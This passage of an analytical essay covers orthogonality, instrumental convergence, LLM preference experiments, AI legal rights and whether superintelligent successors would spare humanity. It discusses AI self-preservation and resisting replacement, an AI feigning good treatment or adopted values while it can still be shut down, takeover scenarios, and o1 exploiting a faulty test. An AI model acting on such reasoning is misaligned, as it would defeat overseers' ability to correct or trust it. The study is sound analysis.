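But Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities rather than designs. A civilisation that wants a battery with a certain capacity needs only one of the many designs that would provide it. Inventors also don't search at random. A chemist, for instance, can rule out millions of combinations without mixing them. Two civilisations might therefore share few inventions and still be able to do almost all the same things. Nielsen's argument is strongest where the details of a design matter. For example, two designs for an AI might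 do the same work equally well but differ in how easily people can correct them.

In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding considers civilisations whose key technologies are close to their physical limits. Agents with almost any goal want efficient tools, so they keep improving them even if nobody plans the overall result. He estimates that humanity could reach the limits of computing power within about 250 years at current growth rates. Since the limits are the same for everyone, he expects advanced civilisations to end up with very similar technology.

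A refusal would prevent this only if everyone stopped trying and no one ever started again. If a worldwide ban had a 5% chance of lapsing each century, it would have about a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000 years. A refusal could last much longer only with something like the self-preserving institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, and those institutions might need advanced AI to sustain it.

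A temporary refusal could still have permanent effects. Suppose a treaty delayed superintelligence by 30 years, and meanwhile a democracy replaced a dictatorship as the leading power. The same technology would still arrive, but it would serve different people. Vinding says that civilisations with the same technology could still differ in how much of space they settle, what information they have, which algorithms they run, and what they value. He suggests working on values and institutions rather than on faster technological progress, because progress is likely to reach the same limits anyway.

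This advice assumes that values are less predictable than technology. Vinding reasons that many different values give people a motive to build efficient computers, whereas efficient computers don't seem to favour any particular values nearly as strongly. Computers have also improved steadily for decades, while it is hard to say in which direction institutions have moved. However, this record is short and comes entirely from a world in which humans were the most intelligent beings. If much greater intelligence led to particular values as reliably as it leads to better computers, a delay would only postpone the point at which those values prevailed.

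## Whether greater intelligence settles what a civilisation wants

Greater intelligence would lead to particular values only if a mind's abilities limit what it wants. In that case, the growth of information processing would determine values as well as power, and it would matter much less who built the most capable minds. The three main views on this are partly compatible. The first is that a mind of any ability might have almost any goal. The second is that minds with different goals might pursue the same intermediate aims, such as resources and survival. The third is that careful reflection might lead very different minds to the same moral views.

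### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.

The argument is easiest to see for an agent that picks the action a with the highest score:

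Score(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The sum covers every possible outcome o, and multiplies U(o), which measures how much the agent wants that outcome, by the probability that the action will bring it about. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and considers more actions. Its goal is specified by U, which an engineer could replace without changing anything else. If someone reversed the ratings that a chess program gives to positions, the program would use the same knowledge and search to try to lose.

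A few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. A mind that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind can't have a goal that it can't represent. But these exceptions don't make good values more likely, because a powerful mind can represent cruel goals as easily as kind ones.

A common objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible in principle and still be very unlikely. Evolution and AI training shape goals and abilities together, and today's language models have no separate part for U that engineers can swap. Suppose 10,000 final goals are possible, but the training methods people use produce one of the same ten goals 95% of the time. The thesis would still be true, but anyone who knew those ten goals could predict the values of most future minds fairly well.

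The objection is correct that we can't infer from the thesis which values to expect. However, in this example the training methods, not intelligence, narrow the range of values. If developers could choose other methods, the values of future minds would still be undetermined.

### Different goals, similar behaviour

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and keep their goals from changing. Bostrom developed this idea and called it instrumental convergence. An AI whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to prove theorems both need computers and electricity, and both will achieve less if somebody switches them off. Each also has a reason to resist a change of goals, since a later version with a different goal would stop working towards the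 current one.

If this is right, greater intelligence could determine much of what powerful minds do without determining their goals. It would also be hard to infer those goals from their behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a new AI cares about human welfare or only about building monuments to itself. The first kind would build solar farms with 95% probability and the second with 90%. After seeing the AI build solar farms, the observer should raise the probability that it cares about human welfare from 50% to only about 51%. The difference would become obvious when the AI stopped accumulating resources and began to spend them.

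MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar point about people in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. If technology later let them design ideal lives, the first might choose constant bliss with hardly any wishes, and the second a life full of fulfilled ambitions.

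An agent can have good reason not to seek resources that would be useful to it. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of completing a task. Taking over more computers would raise this to 99.5% if its operators didn't notice, but there is a 2% risk that they would notice and shut it down first. Its overall chance would fall to about 97.5%, so it should leave the computers alone. The argument for instrumental convergence is strongest for goals that more resources always advance, such as proving as many theorems as possible, and for agents that nobody can stop.

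The claim that agents will protect their goals is also open to dispute. Some people want to do whatever is right, not just what they now believe is right. Philosophers call this wanting to do good *de dicto*. Such a person would welcome a sound argument that changed her mind, because refusing to listen would make her more likely to do wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that few people today are like this, and that most want more of the things they like, including their own power.

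### Would reflection lead to agreement?

Even minds that all wanted to do what is right might disagree about what that is. MacAskill (2025) defines moral realism in *Better Futures* as the view that there are facts about value that are true whatever anyone thinks. A realist can hope that better minds will discover these facts, much as two civilisations that had never met would both find that 7 is prime.

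Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral facts, but some expect agreement anyway. People share many basic preferences, and some of their moral disagreements come from different factual beliefs. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. A superintelligent adviser might settle such factual questions and point out mistakes in reasoning. MacAskill suggests that an anti-realist can replace the realist's idea of the correct moral view with the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection.

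MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that moral realism, even if true, would not make it likely that most powerful people will both reach the right view and act on it. The right view may seem strange, even alien, to most people. Internalists hold that anyone who believes an act is wrong is thereby motivated to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to learn the truth, as someone might avoid a lecture on how much she ought to give to charity. Externalists deny that moral beliefs necessarily motivate. If they are right, everyone could learn the truth and carry on as before.

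The internalist case leaves more room for agreement than this suggests. People who did learn the truth would be motivated to act on it, and probably to teach it to others. It's also hard for a whole society to avoid an idea forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think wide agreement is more likely if realism is true.

If anti-realism is true, there seems to be little reason to expect different people's reflections to end in the same place. Consider two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical systems can have it and which experiences are best. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to move from their present views. If they faced twenty such questions and had an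 independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would have about a 12% chance of agreeing on them all.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after 100 miles. If every step were in a random direction, the typical distance between them would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so it would be 100 times greater after a million steps than after a hundred. But if good arguments drew both walkers even slightly towards the same place, the distance would eventually stop growing. The dispute is about whether good arguments have this effect, so the comparison illustrates their view but doesn't support it.

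The spread of opposition to slavery and support for democracy may not show that greater intelligence leads civilisations towards particular values. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we judge the past by the values this history gave us, so moral change would look like progress wherever it had led. The trend could come from an accident of history, the needs of industrial economies or pressure to conform. For example, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Oppressed groups have also won many of their rights by organising and protesting. The more than 70 billion land animals that factory farms slaughter each year can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

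Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic either, even though people who have satisfied most of their own wants should in principle have more to spend on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

These arguments concern a demanding kind of agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, so people who agreed about most things could still miss nearly all the available value. However, the two utilitarians in the example would agree on 18 of the 20 questions on average. A broad feature may be far more predictable than its details, as with the invention of writing. For example, most reflective civilisations might reject torture for entertainment without agreeing on which experiences are best.

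MacAskill and Moorhouse question the common expectation that humans would agree with one another after reflection but not with AIs or aliens, because they think the preferences humans share are too vague to settle the details. They think it more likely either that something about the world leads all kinds of mind towards the same views, or that even humans will end up disagreeing widely. If humans do disagree widely, keeping them in charge would not by itself ensure that the future matched any particular person's values.

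### Trade between value systems

People who never agree might still each get most of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority who want a pleasant society much like ours without its faults, and a minority who want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get a future close to their ideal. Groups can also share resources instead of dividing them. If one group valued bliss and another valued wisdom, dividing everything equally would give each about half of what it could have had alone, while a single society of people who were both blissful and wise might give each 90%.

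Trade helps most when the parties care about different things. Two religions that each want the universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, though either could make a deal with environmentalists. Trade also helps less when several groups have values that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them, because no group then reaches a point where it would lose little by giving up the rest.

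People with a linear view may therefore get little more than the share of resources they start with. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 had altruistic preferences at the time of bargaining, altruists would make up about one in 100 people with roughly linear preferences. Trade would then leave most resources serving other aims.

Bargaining also lets people make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts far more reliable, but the same technology might make threats more credible. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value.

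They still think partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a very good future. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments in the essay.

Trade would only partly substitute for moral agreement, because the result depends on who has power at the start and on what would happen if the talks failed. A group that started without resources would have nothing to offer, and a dictator who owned everything would not need to bargain. If everyone instead reached the same values, it would matter much less which country or company had led the development of AI.

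### What experiments on AI models show

Researchers can't yet observe superintelligent minds, but they can check whether language models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. Here, "preference" means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which they preferred. They repeated each question many times and in both orders. They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², which implies

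P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. For example, if x's mean utility is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of utilities predicts nearly all of its choices.

The utilities fitted the models' preferences better as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose by tossing a coin, 25% would. The utilities of more capable models were also more similar to one another. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

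The same experiments give mixed support to instrumental convergence. More capable models were more likely to value a situation by the outcomes it would probably lead to, and were more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. But they did not have a stronger preference for gaining power without force, and they tended to have a weaker preference for gaining it by force. The models were answering hypothetical questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

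Later studies have confirmed that models' answers are coherent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models on four topics, including animals and public policy, and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back for testing. But according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use the models' preferences to motivate better work. A model can evidently rank outcomes consistently without making extra effort to bring about those it ranks highly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found that preferences inferred from a model's choices described its later actions much better than the preferences it stated.

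Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and answered one from each pair. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Some models tended to choose the first option, and others the second. Without the six models most biased in this way, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

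The models agreed more on some choices than on others. The typical correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for types of question but only 0.5 to 0.6 for work from different industries, and a few pairs didn't agree at all. When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything, an AI grader classed 84% of the 400 essays as "contemplative". When the models also had a web browser and other tools, they did quite different things. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

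A model's preferences also depend on its task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 outcomes, either directly or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other varied by a factor of 2.47.

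Some of these changes affected serious questions. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there while it was working on a school essay. It never did so when asked directly. Context affected Sonnet the most and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but greater capability doesn't guarantee that a model will have the same preferences in every situation.

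Differences in prompt wording can make models seem to disagree when they don't. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an experiment in which models decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. Once the prompt no longer asked for advice or named a famous dilemma, all four OpenAI models gave utilitarian answers almost every time.

### Shared values or shared training data?

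Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models become more alike because they learn from much of the same text. The same thing could happen to students who answer yes-or-no questions after studying the same textbook. If each student independently gives the textbook's answer with probability p, two students agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Weak students (p = 0.6) agree 52% of the time, and strong students (p = 0.95) agree about 90% of the time. Agreement rises with ability even if the textbook is wrong. It would also rise if there were a moral truth that better minds could see more clearly, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

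Other results support the textbook. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The values behind the models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more between every pair of models, and at 0.99 with those of 47 human participants. We would expect this of models trained on human writing, though a realist could reply that humans are already close to the moral truth. That reply is harder to make for GPT-4o, whose fitted utilities in *Utility Engineering* implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Few people would accept that ratio as a moral truth, and the exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues measured suggest that such figures depend heavily on context.

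Further training can also change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used census data to simulate a citizens' assembly and trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of its choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training method also limited changes to how the model processed ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities. This is modest support for the orthogonality thesis, since the training changed the model's preferences without making it more intelligent. It doesn't show that the method would work on a far more capable model, which might resist the training or only appear to adopt the new preferences.

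Training data may not fully explain what models prefer. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Companies have no obvious reason to train for this, because many customers want AI to do their tedious work. But the researchers couldn't compare the models with earlier versions that had learned only from text, so they can't say whether the preference came from the text or from later training.

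A better test would be to train separate series of models on texts with opposing values, for example one series on texts from societies that accepted slavery and another on texts from societies that condemned it. If the values of the different series became more alike as the models grew more capable, this would be good evidence that intelligence itself influences values. If each series followed its own texts more closely, we could infer little from the similarity of today's models about what other intelligent minds would want.

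## Whether a post-human civilisation would discard or preserve humanity

Minds much more powerful than human ones could decide what happens to people without liking or hating them, just as a developer can drain a marsh without disliking the frogs in it. Humanity's fate may therefore depend on whether people are useful, are dangerous or take many resources to support, as well as on whether anyone cares about them. Whether humanity survives also depends on what counts as preserving it, since a future could keep any one of the following and lose most of the others.

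| What survives | A future that keeps it and loses most of the rest |
|---|---|
| Living humans | People live comfortably on a reserve while machines make every important decision |
| Uploaded minds | Copies of people run on computers built from the dismantled Earth |
| Human control | A few people command all the machines and let everyone else die |
| Human values | No people remain, but their successors care about friendship, fairness and knowledge |
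| Records | Archives hold every book and genome, and nothing else human is left |

Someone who expects humanity to live on in its machines and someone who expects it to die out may be predicting the same future. People disagree about whether uploading preserves anyone. One objection is that if a scan left the original person unharmed, she and her copy would live separate lives, and she would hardly agree to be killed because the copy was still running. Others think a person survives if her memories and character continue, as they would in the copy.

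### Why successors might discard humans

In *The Engineered Future*, Tyler calls the survival of unmodified humans a popular fantasy. He says films show it because they need human actors and characters that audiences can identify with. Evolution improves organisms through random mutation, sexual reproduction and selection. Engineers can use all of these and can also design deliberately, combine parts from unrelated species, pass on improvements acquired during life, and test designs in simulation. Tyler expects the results to outperform anything that evolved. Natural selection has left existing organisms full of flaws and very hard to understand or repair, so he thinks engineers will replace most of today's biological machinery rather than improve it, and that most existing organisms will disappear with it.

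The larger set of tools is a good reason to expect engineered designs to win at almost any task eventually, but the species they outperform need not disappear. Tyler points out that jets dive faster than peregrine falcons. Jets don't compete with falcons for prey, though, and many peregrines now nest on skyscrapers. Species mostly die out when people take their land, hunt them or poison them. Tyler is right that technology is already causing extinctions, but the main threat to a species is a rival for the same resources, whether or not that rival is better designed.

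Horses show what can happen to a species that loses its economic use. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work. It now has nearly 7 million horses, mainly because people enjoy them.

Humans could lose their economic use in the same way if machines did their work for less. People might always be able to find jobs at some wage, but that wage might not buy enough food. A wheat field yields roughly 0.4 watts of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year. A person needs about 100 watts, so feeding one takes at least 250 square metres. A solar farm on the same land would produce 1,250 watts or more, enough to run one H100 chip and a modest robot. If that equipment did more valuable work than the person, its owner could pay more for the land.

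Unlike horses, people own property and can vote. They could live on rents, dividends or pensions long after their wages fell below subsistence, unless they lost their legal rights through gradual disempowerment.

A civilisation that wanted more computing power would have other uses for the things humans depend on. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth, and that computers need mass and energy. An AI whose goals always benefited from more computation would therefore have a reason to use the Sun, and perhaps the Earth too.

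### Could law and trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AI systems some legal rights would make people safer. Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80%. The AI would expect this and have a reason to resist. The state would probably side with the company, so the AI would also have a reason to disempower people in general.

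The following figures illustrate the problem. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to humans and the second is its value to the AI.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept the peace.

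Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. People could withdraw the right as AI improved, so the AI would have little reason to trust it. The right would also help the AI only by making people worse off.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because if either side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue. Their proposal relies on billions of ordinary bargains, each of which leaves both sides slightly better off and gives them a reason to want each other to survive.

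Suppose trade is worth 0.2 a year to each side, and each values a benefit 5% less for every year it has to wait. All future trade is then worth 0.2/0.05 = 4, which raises the value of peace from 3 to 7. Attacking a peaceful opponent still brings only 4, so it is now worse than keeping the peace. However, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because in this example each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to do so.

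*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes similar rights, including each AI's right to own the computers it needs and its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If one AI tried to seize power, the others would have a reason to join humans in stopping it, since they might be its next victims. This seems plausible among AI systems of similar strength, but their agreement might not cover people. European empires made treaties with one another about territory while taking land from the people who already lived there.

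Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI with very roughly human abilities. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. In the example above, if victory also gave the AI land and energy worth another 5, attacking a peaceful humanity would be worth 9, more than the 7 it could get from peace. People would also have to grant these rights while they were still strong and trust AI to respect human property later. They would be in the same position as a state giving up territory to a rival that is growing stronger.

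### What comparative advantage can't promise

Even an AI that was better than people at everything might gain by trading with them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) explains this principle, called comparative advantage, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, using two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

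Salib and Goldstein think this could keep human work valuable for longer than many people expect. An AI's time might become too valuable to spend on jobs a person could do.

Yudkowsky objects that the calculation takes the Sylvanians' existence for granted. In the 45 hours they spend making 45 hot dogs, the same number of Freedonian workers could make 75. If Sylvania's farmland could feed either group, Freedonia might gain more by replacing the Sylvanians than by trading with them. Similarly, an AI might value what people could make with some sunlight and still prefer to keep that sunlight for its own use.

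A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* argues that a person who wants to calculate prime numbers gains if someone else grows her food, because her time is limited. An AI can do more work by adding hardware, so hiring people would save it time only while hardware was scarce. That scarcity would also give the AI a reason to want the energy and materials that people use.

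On another LessWrong page, also called *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that this depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods, and mentioned "cost disease". As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy, and services that machines had improved less took up a larger share. If people remained the only ones who could provide certain services, their share of income might hold up or even grow.

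Somebody would have to want those services. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, imagines an economy in which robots produce all the essentials and people earn their living by amusing one another. People pay the robot companies for food, but efficient robots don't buy amusement, so most of the money never returns to the people who spent it. Business owners could still spend their profits on human performers, but Moravec doubts that a voting majority would put up with depending on the owners.

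### Keeping humans out of curiosity

A post-human civilisation might also preserve humans to learn about its own origins, or about how intelligent species on other planets are likely to develop. It would need far fewer than eight billion people for this. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate almost any percentage in a population to within about one percentage point, and a larger sample would add little.

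A post-human civilisation that was curious about humanity might not need living people. *Against Coercion* mentions discussions of a superintelligence that replaces human civilisation with a digital copy, which would provide whatever the superintelligence needed from humanity without the risks people pose or the resources they use. Humans have treated smallpox similarly, eradicating the disease but keeping samples in two laboratories. Curiosity is therefore a fairly good reason to expect records of humanity to survive, but a poor reason to expect that most people would.

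### How much it would cost to spare the Earth

Even a civilisation that gained nothing from people might spare them if doing so were cheap enough. Suppose it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth. The light spreads over a sphere with radius d, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the Earth blocks a disc with its own radius R. The fraction of sunlight that the civilisation would give up is

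πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about half a billionth (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the Sun's output. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. Keeping people alive without the rest of nature could take much less power.

| What the civilisation provides | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
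|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people at 100 watts each | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All the energy that humanity now uses | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Yudkowsky replies that an AI would need a reason to give up even a little energy. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. He wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford it. Likewise, an AI with no interest in people would prefer to have slightly more energy. Yudkowsky adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. The amount in the first row of the table is only a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

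This is a sound reply to the claim that the size of the solar system guarantees human safety. Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would take all the Sun's energy rather than a modest amount. He thinks that companies will keep replacing easy-going systems with more persistent ones, because persistent ones solve harder problems and earn more. He also thinks an easy-going system might build an ambitious one to do its work. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer program. A fault in the test stopped the program from starting, so o1 found a second fault and used it to start the program in a way that revealed the answer. This shows that training can make an AI very persistent at a task, but o1 needed no more resources once it had the answer.

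The figure of half a billionth also assumes that the civilisation leaves the Sun intact. If it took the Sun apart for materials, it would have to light the Earth artificially. Doing so for a billion years would take about 5.5 × 10³³ joules, or one part in 33 trillion of the energy in the Sun's mass. A civilisation that could convert most of that mass into energy could easily supply this amount.

Sparing people would hold AI-run industry back most at the beginning, when it had only the Earth's resources to use. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If machines gave off a tenth as much heat again, the planet would warm by about 6°C, even without counting effects such as melting ice. That much heat is roughly 600 times humanity's present energy use, but energy use that doubled every year would reach it in a little over nine years. To keep the Earth habitable, the machines would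 have to slow their growth or move into space sooner. An impatient AI might care far more about this delay than about later giving up the roughly half a billionth of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth.

### Would a little kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, argues that very slight concern for humans might be enough to save them. He thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to respecting the wishes of weaker creatures that happen to exist. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings we have observed, so he sees little reason to be confident that AI systems would devote less than a trillionth. A mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include some kindness. This concern would take almost none of an AI's resources, so competition would hardly select against it. AI systems also learn from human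 writing, and developers train them to treat people well.

A trillionth of the Sun's output would provide about 19 times as much energy as humanity now uses, but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People could survive on it in artificial habitats, but most forests and oceans could not stay as they are. A millionth would provide about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

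Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, accepts that a trillionth spent in exactly the right way could give people now alive a good future. He doubts it would go to what people want, because there are so many ways to care about weaker beings. An AI might grant wishes that people had not thought through, or change people into something it liked better. People are very fond of dogs, but have changed them in a similar way, breeding the descendants of wolves into pugs, some of which struggle to breathe.

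Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. People might die in a war during the takeover, or because several AI systems cared a little about them but failed to cooperate, or because one system was spiteful. Kindness also has to affect what the most powerful systems do. If one AI would spare the Earth and a stronger one would not, the first would have to offer the second something in return or restrain it.

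Developers could aim for much more than slight concern for people. If the orthogonality thesis is right, their success would depend largely on how they built and trained the AI. They couldn't easily check whether they had succeeded, because even an AI that cared nothing for people would have good reason to treat them well while people could still switch it off.

### Moravec's descendants

Moravec describes a future in which humanity survives in several of these senses at once. He expects robots to do nearly all the work by about 2050. Governments would tax the robot companies to fund pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Only humans would vote, and their main political task would be to protect these pensions.

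Each company will have laws built into its software so that it has no motive to break them. "Police" clauses will make law-abiding companies act together against any that break the law, and other rules will split companies that grow too large. People will be free to improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further will have to leave the Earth and give up their vote, pension and legal protection, in return for enough money to start a home in space.

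Moravec calls both these emigrants and robot companies whose owners on Earth have failed "Exes". They repeatedly redesign themselves and exchange designs, so it gradually becomes hard to tell which were once people. The Exes become extremely varied, but those that fall behind may be "eaten" by others, which take over their materials and useful thoughts. He thinks this could often happen to humans who leave the Earth too late.

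He nevertheless expects the Exes to inherit much from humanity. Former companies will probably keep much of corporate law, and former humans will have little reason to become psychopaths. A person can keep up relationships with only about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember how billions of others had behaved, so cheats would find it hard to get partners. Each Ex might also keep a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changed. Constitutions would evolve much as genes do, because those that worked well would spread.

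The weak point is the Earth's security. Moravec expects the space frontier to develop faster than the tame economy on Earth. If the frontier economy grew 5% a year faster, the selection formula implies that the ratio of its size to the Earth's would rise about 150-fold in a century and 22,000-fold in two. Moravec suggests that companies' police clauses could extend to defending the planet, but he also says that former companies will rewrite themselves until their built-in laws matter less. Reputation might not protect people either. A bank that underpays its cleaners doesn't usually lose its credit rating, and an Ex that mistreated humans might still be reliable towards other Exes. Moravec gives good reasons to expect Exes to be honest with one another, but much weaker reasons to expect humans' comfortable retirement to last.

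### Would replacement be a loss?

Moravec writes that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have produced a "worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. He sees continuity in either case, though others see an ending. He thinks of intelligent machines much as parents think of their children, and parents don't usually think the future has gone wrong because their children will outlive them.

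Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI through rewards), told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that power will inevitably pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could regard AI as their offspring and be proud of it.

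Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it might still be bad. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom warns against basing a hopeful view on the long trend from single cells to conscious, cooperative beings. Even if life had died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone there could think about its history, everyone able to look back would still see an unbroken record of progress, because they could live only where life had survived. And even if progress so far had been inevitable, it might not continue.

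The writer Daniel Faggella would accept humanity's replacement only by a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities. Someone who shares this view could oppose building superintelligence now, on the grounds that nobody knows how to make one that would qualify.

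The two sides can be closer than they seem. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* is a review by someone who favours building superintelligence. It quotes a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". They object to attempting this so soon that humanity dies. Yudkowsky has also described a good future as one with conscious beings who care about each other and have fun, and such beings need not be human.

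In Bostrom's most extreme case, competition leaves no conscious beings at all, and this could happen gradually. Uploaded people could begin by paying a specialised program to do their arithmetic, and later might pay other programs to speak for them and eventually to manage their goals. Each step would save money, so people who kept doing everything themselves would lose business to those who didn't. The economy might end up consisting of programs that cooperated very effectively but never formed a person. Most people think a company has no experiences apart from those of its staff. If so, a company of unconscious programs would have none.

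Bostrom calls the result an "uninhabited society", because it would be rich and technologically advanced but nobody would be there to benefit. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such, since he thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He says efficient minds might be roughly human in scope, if their parts had to fit one another closely, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this.

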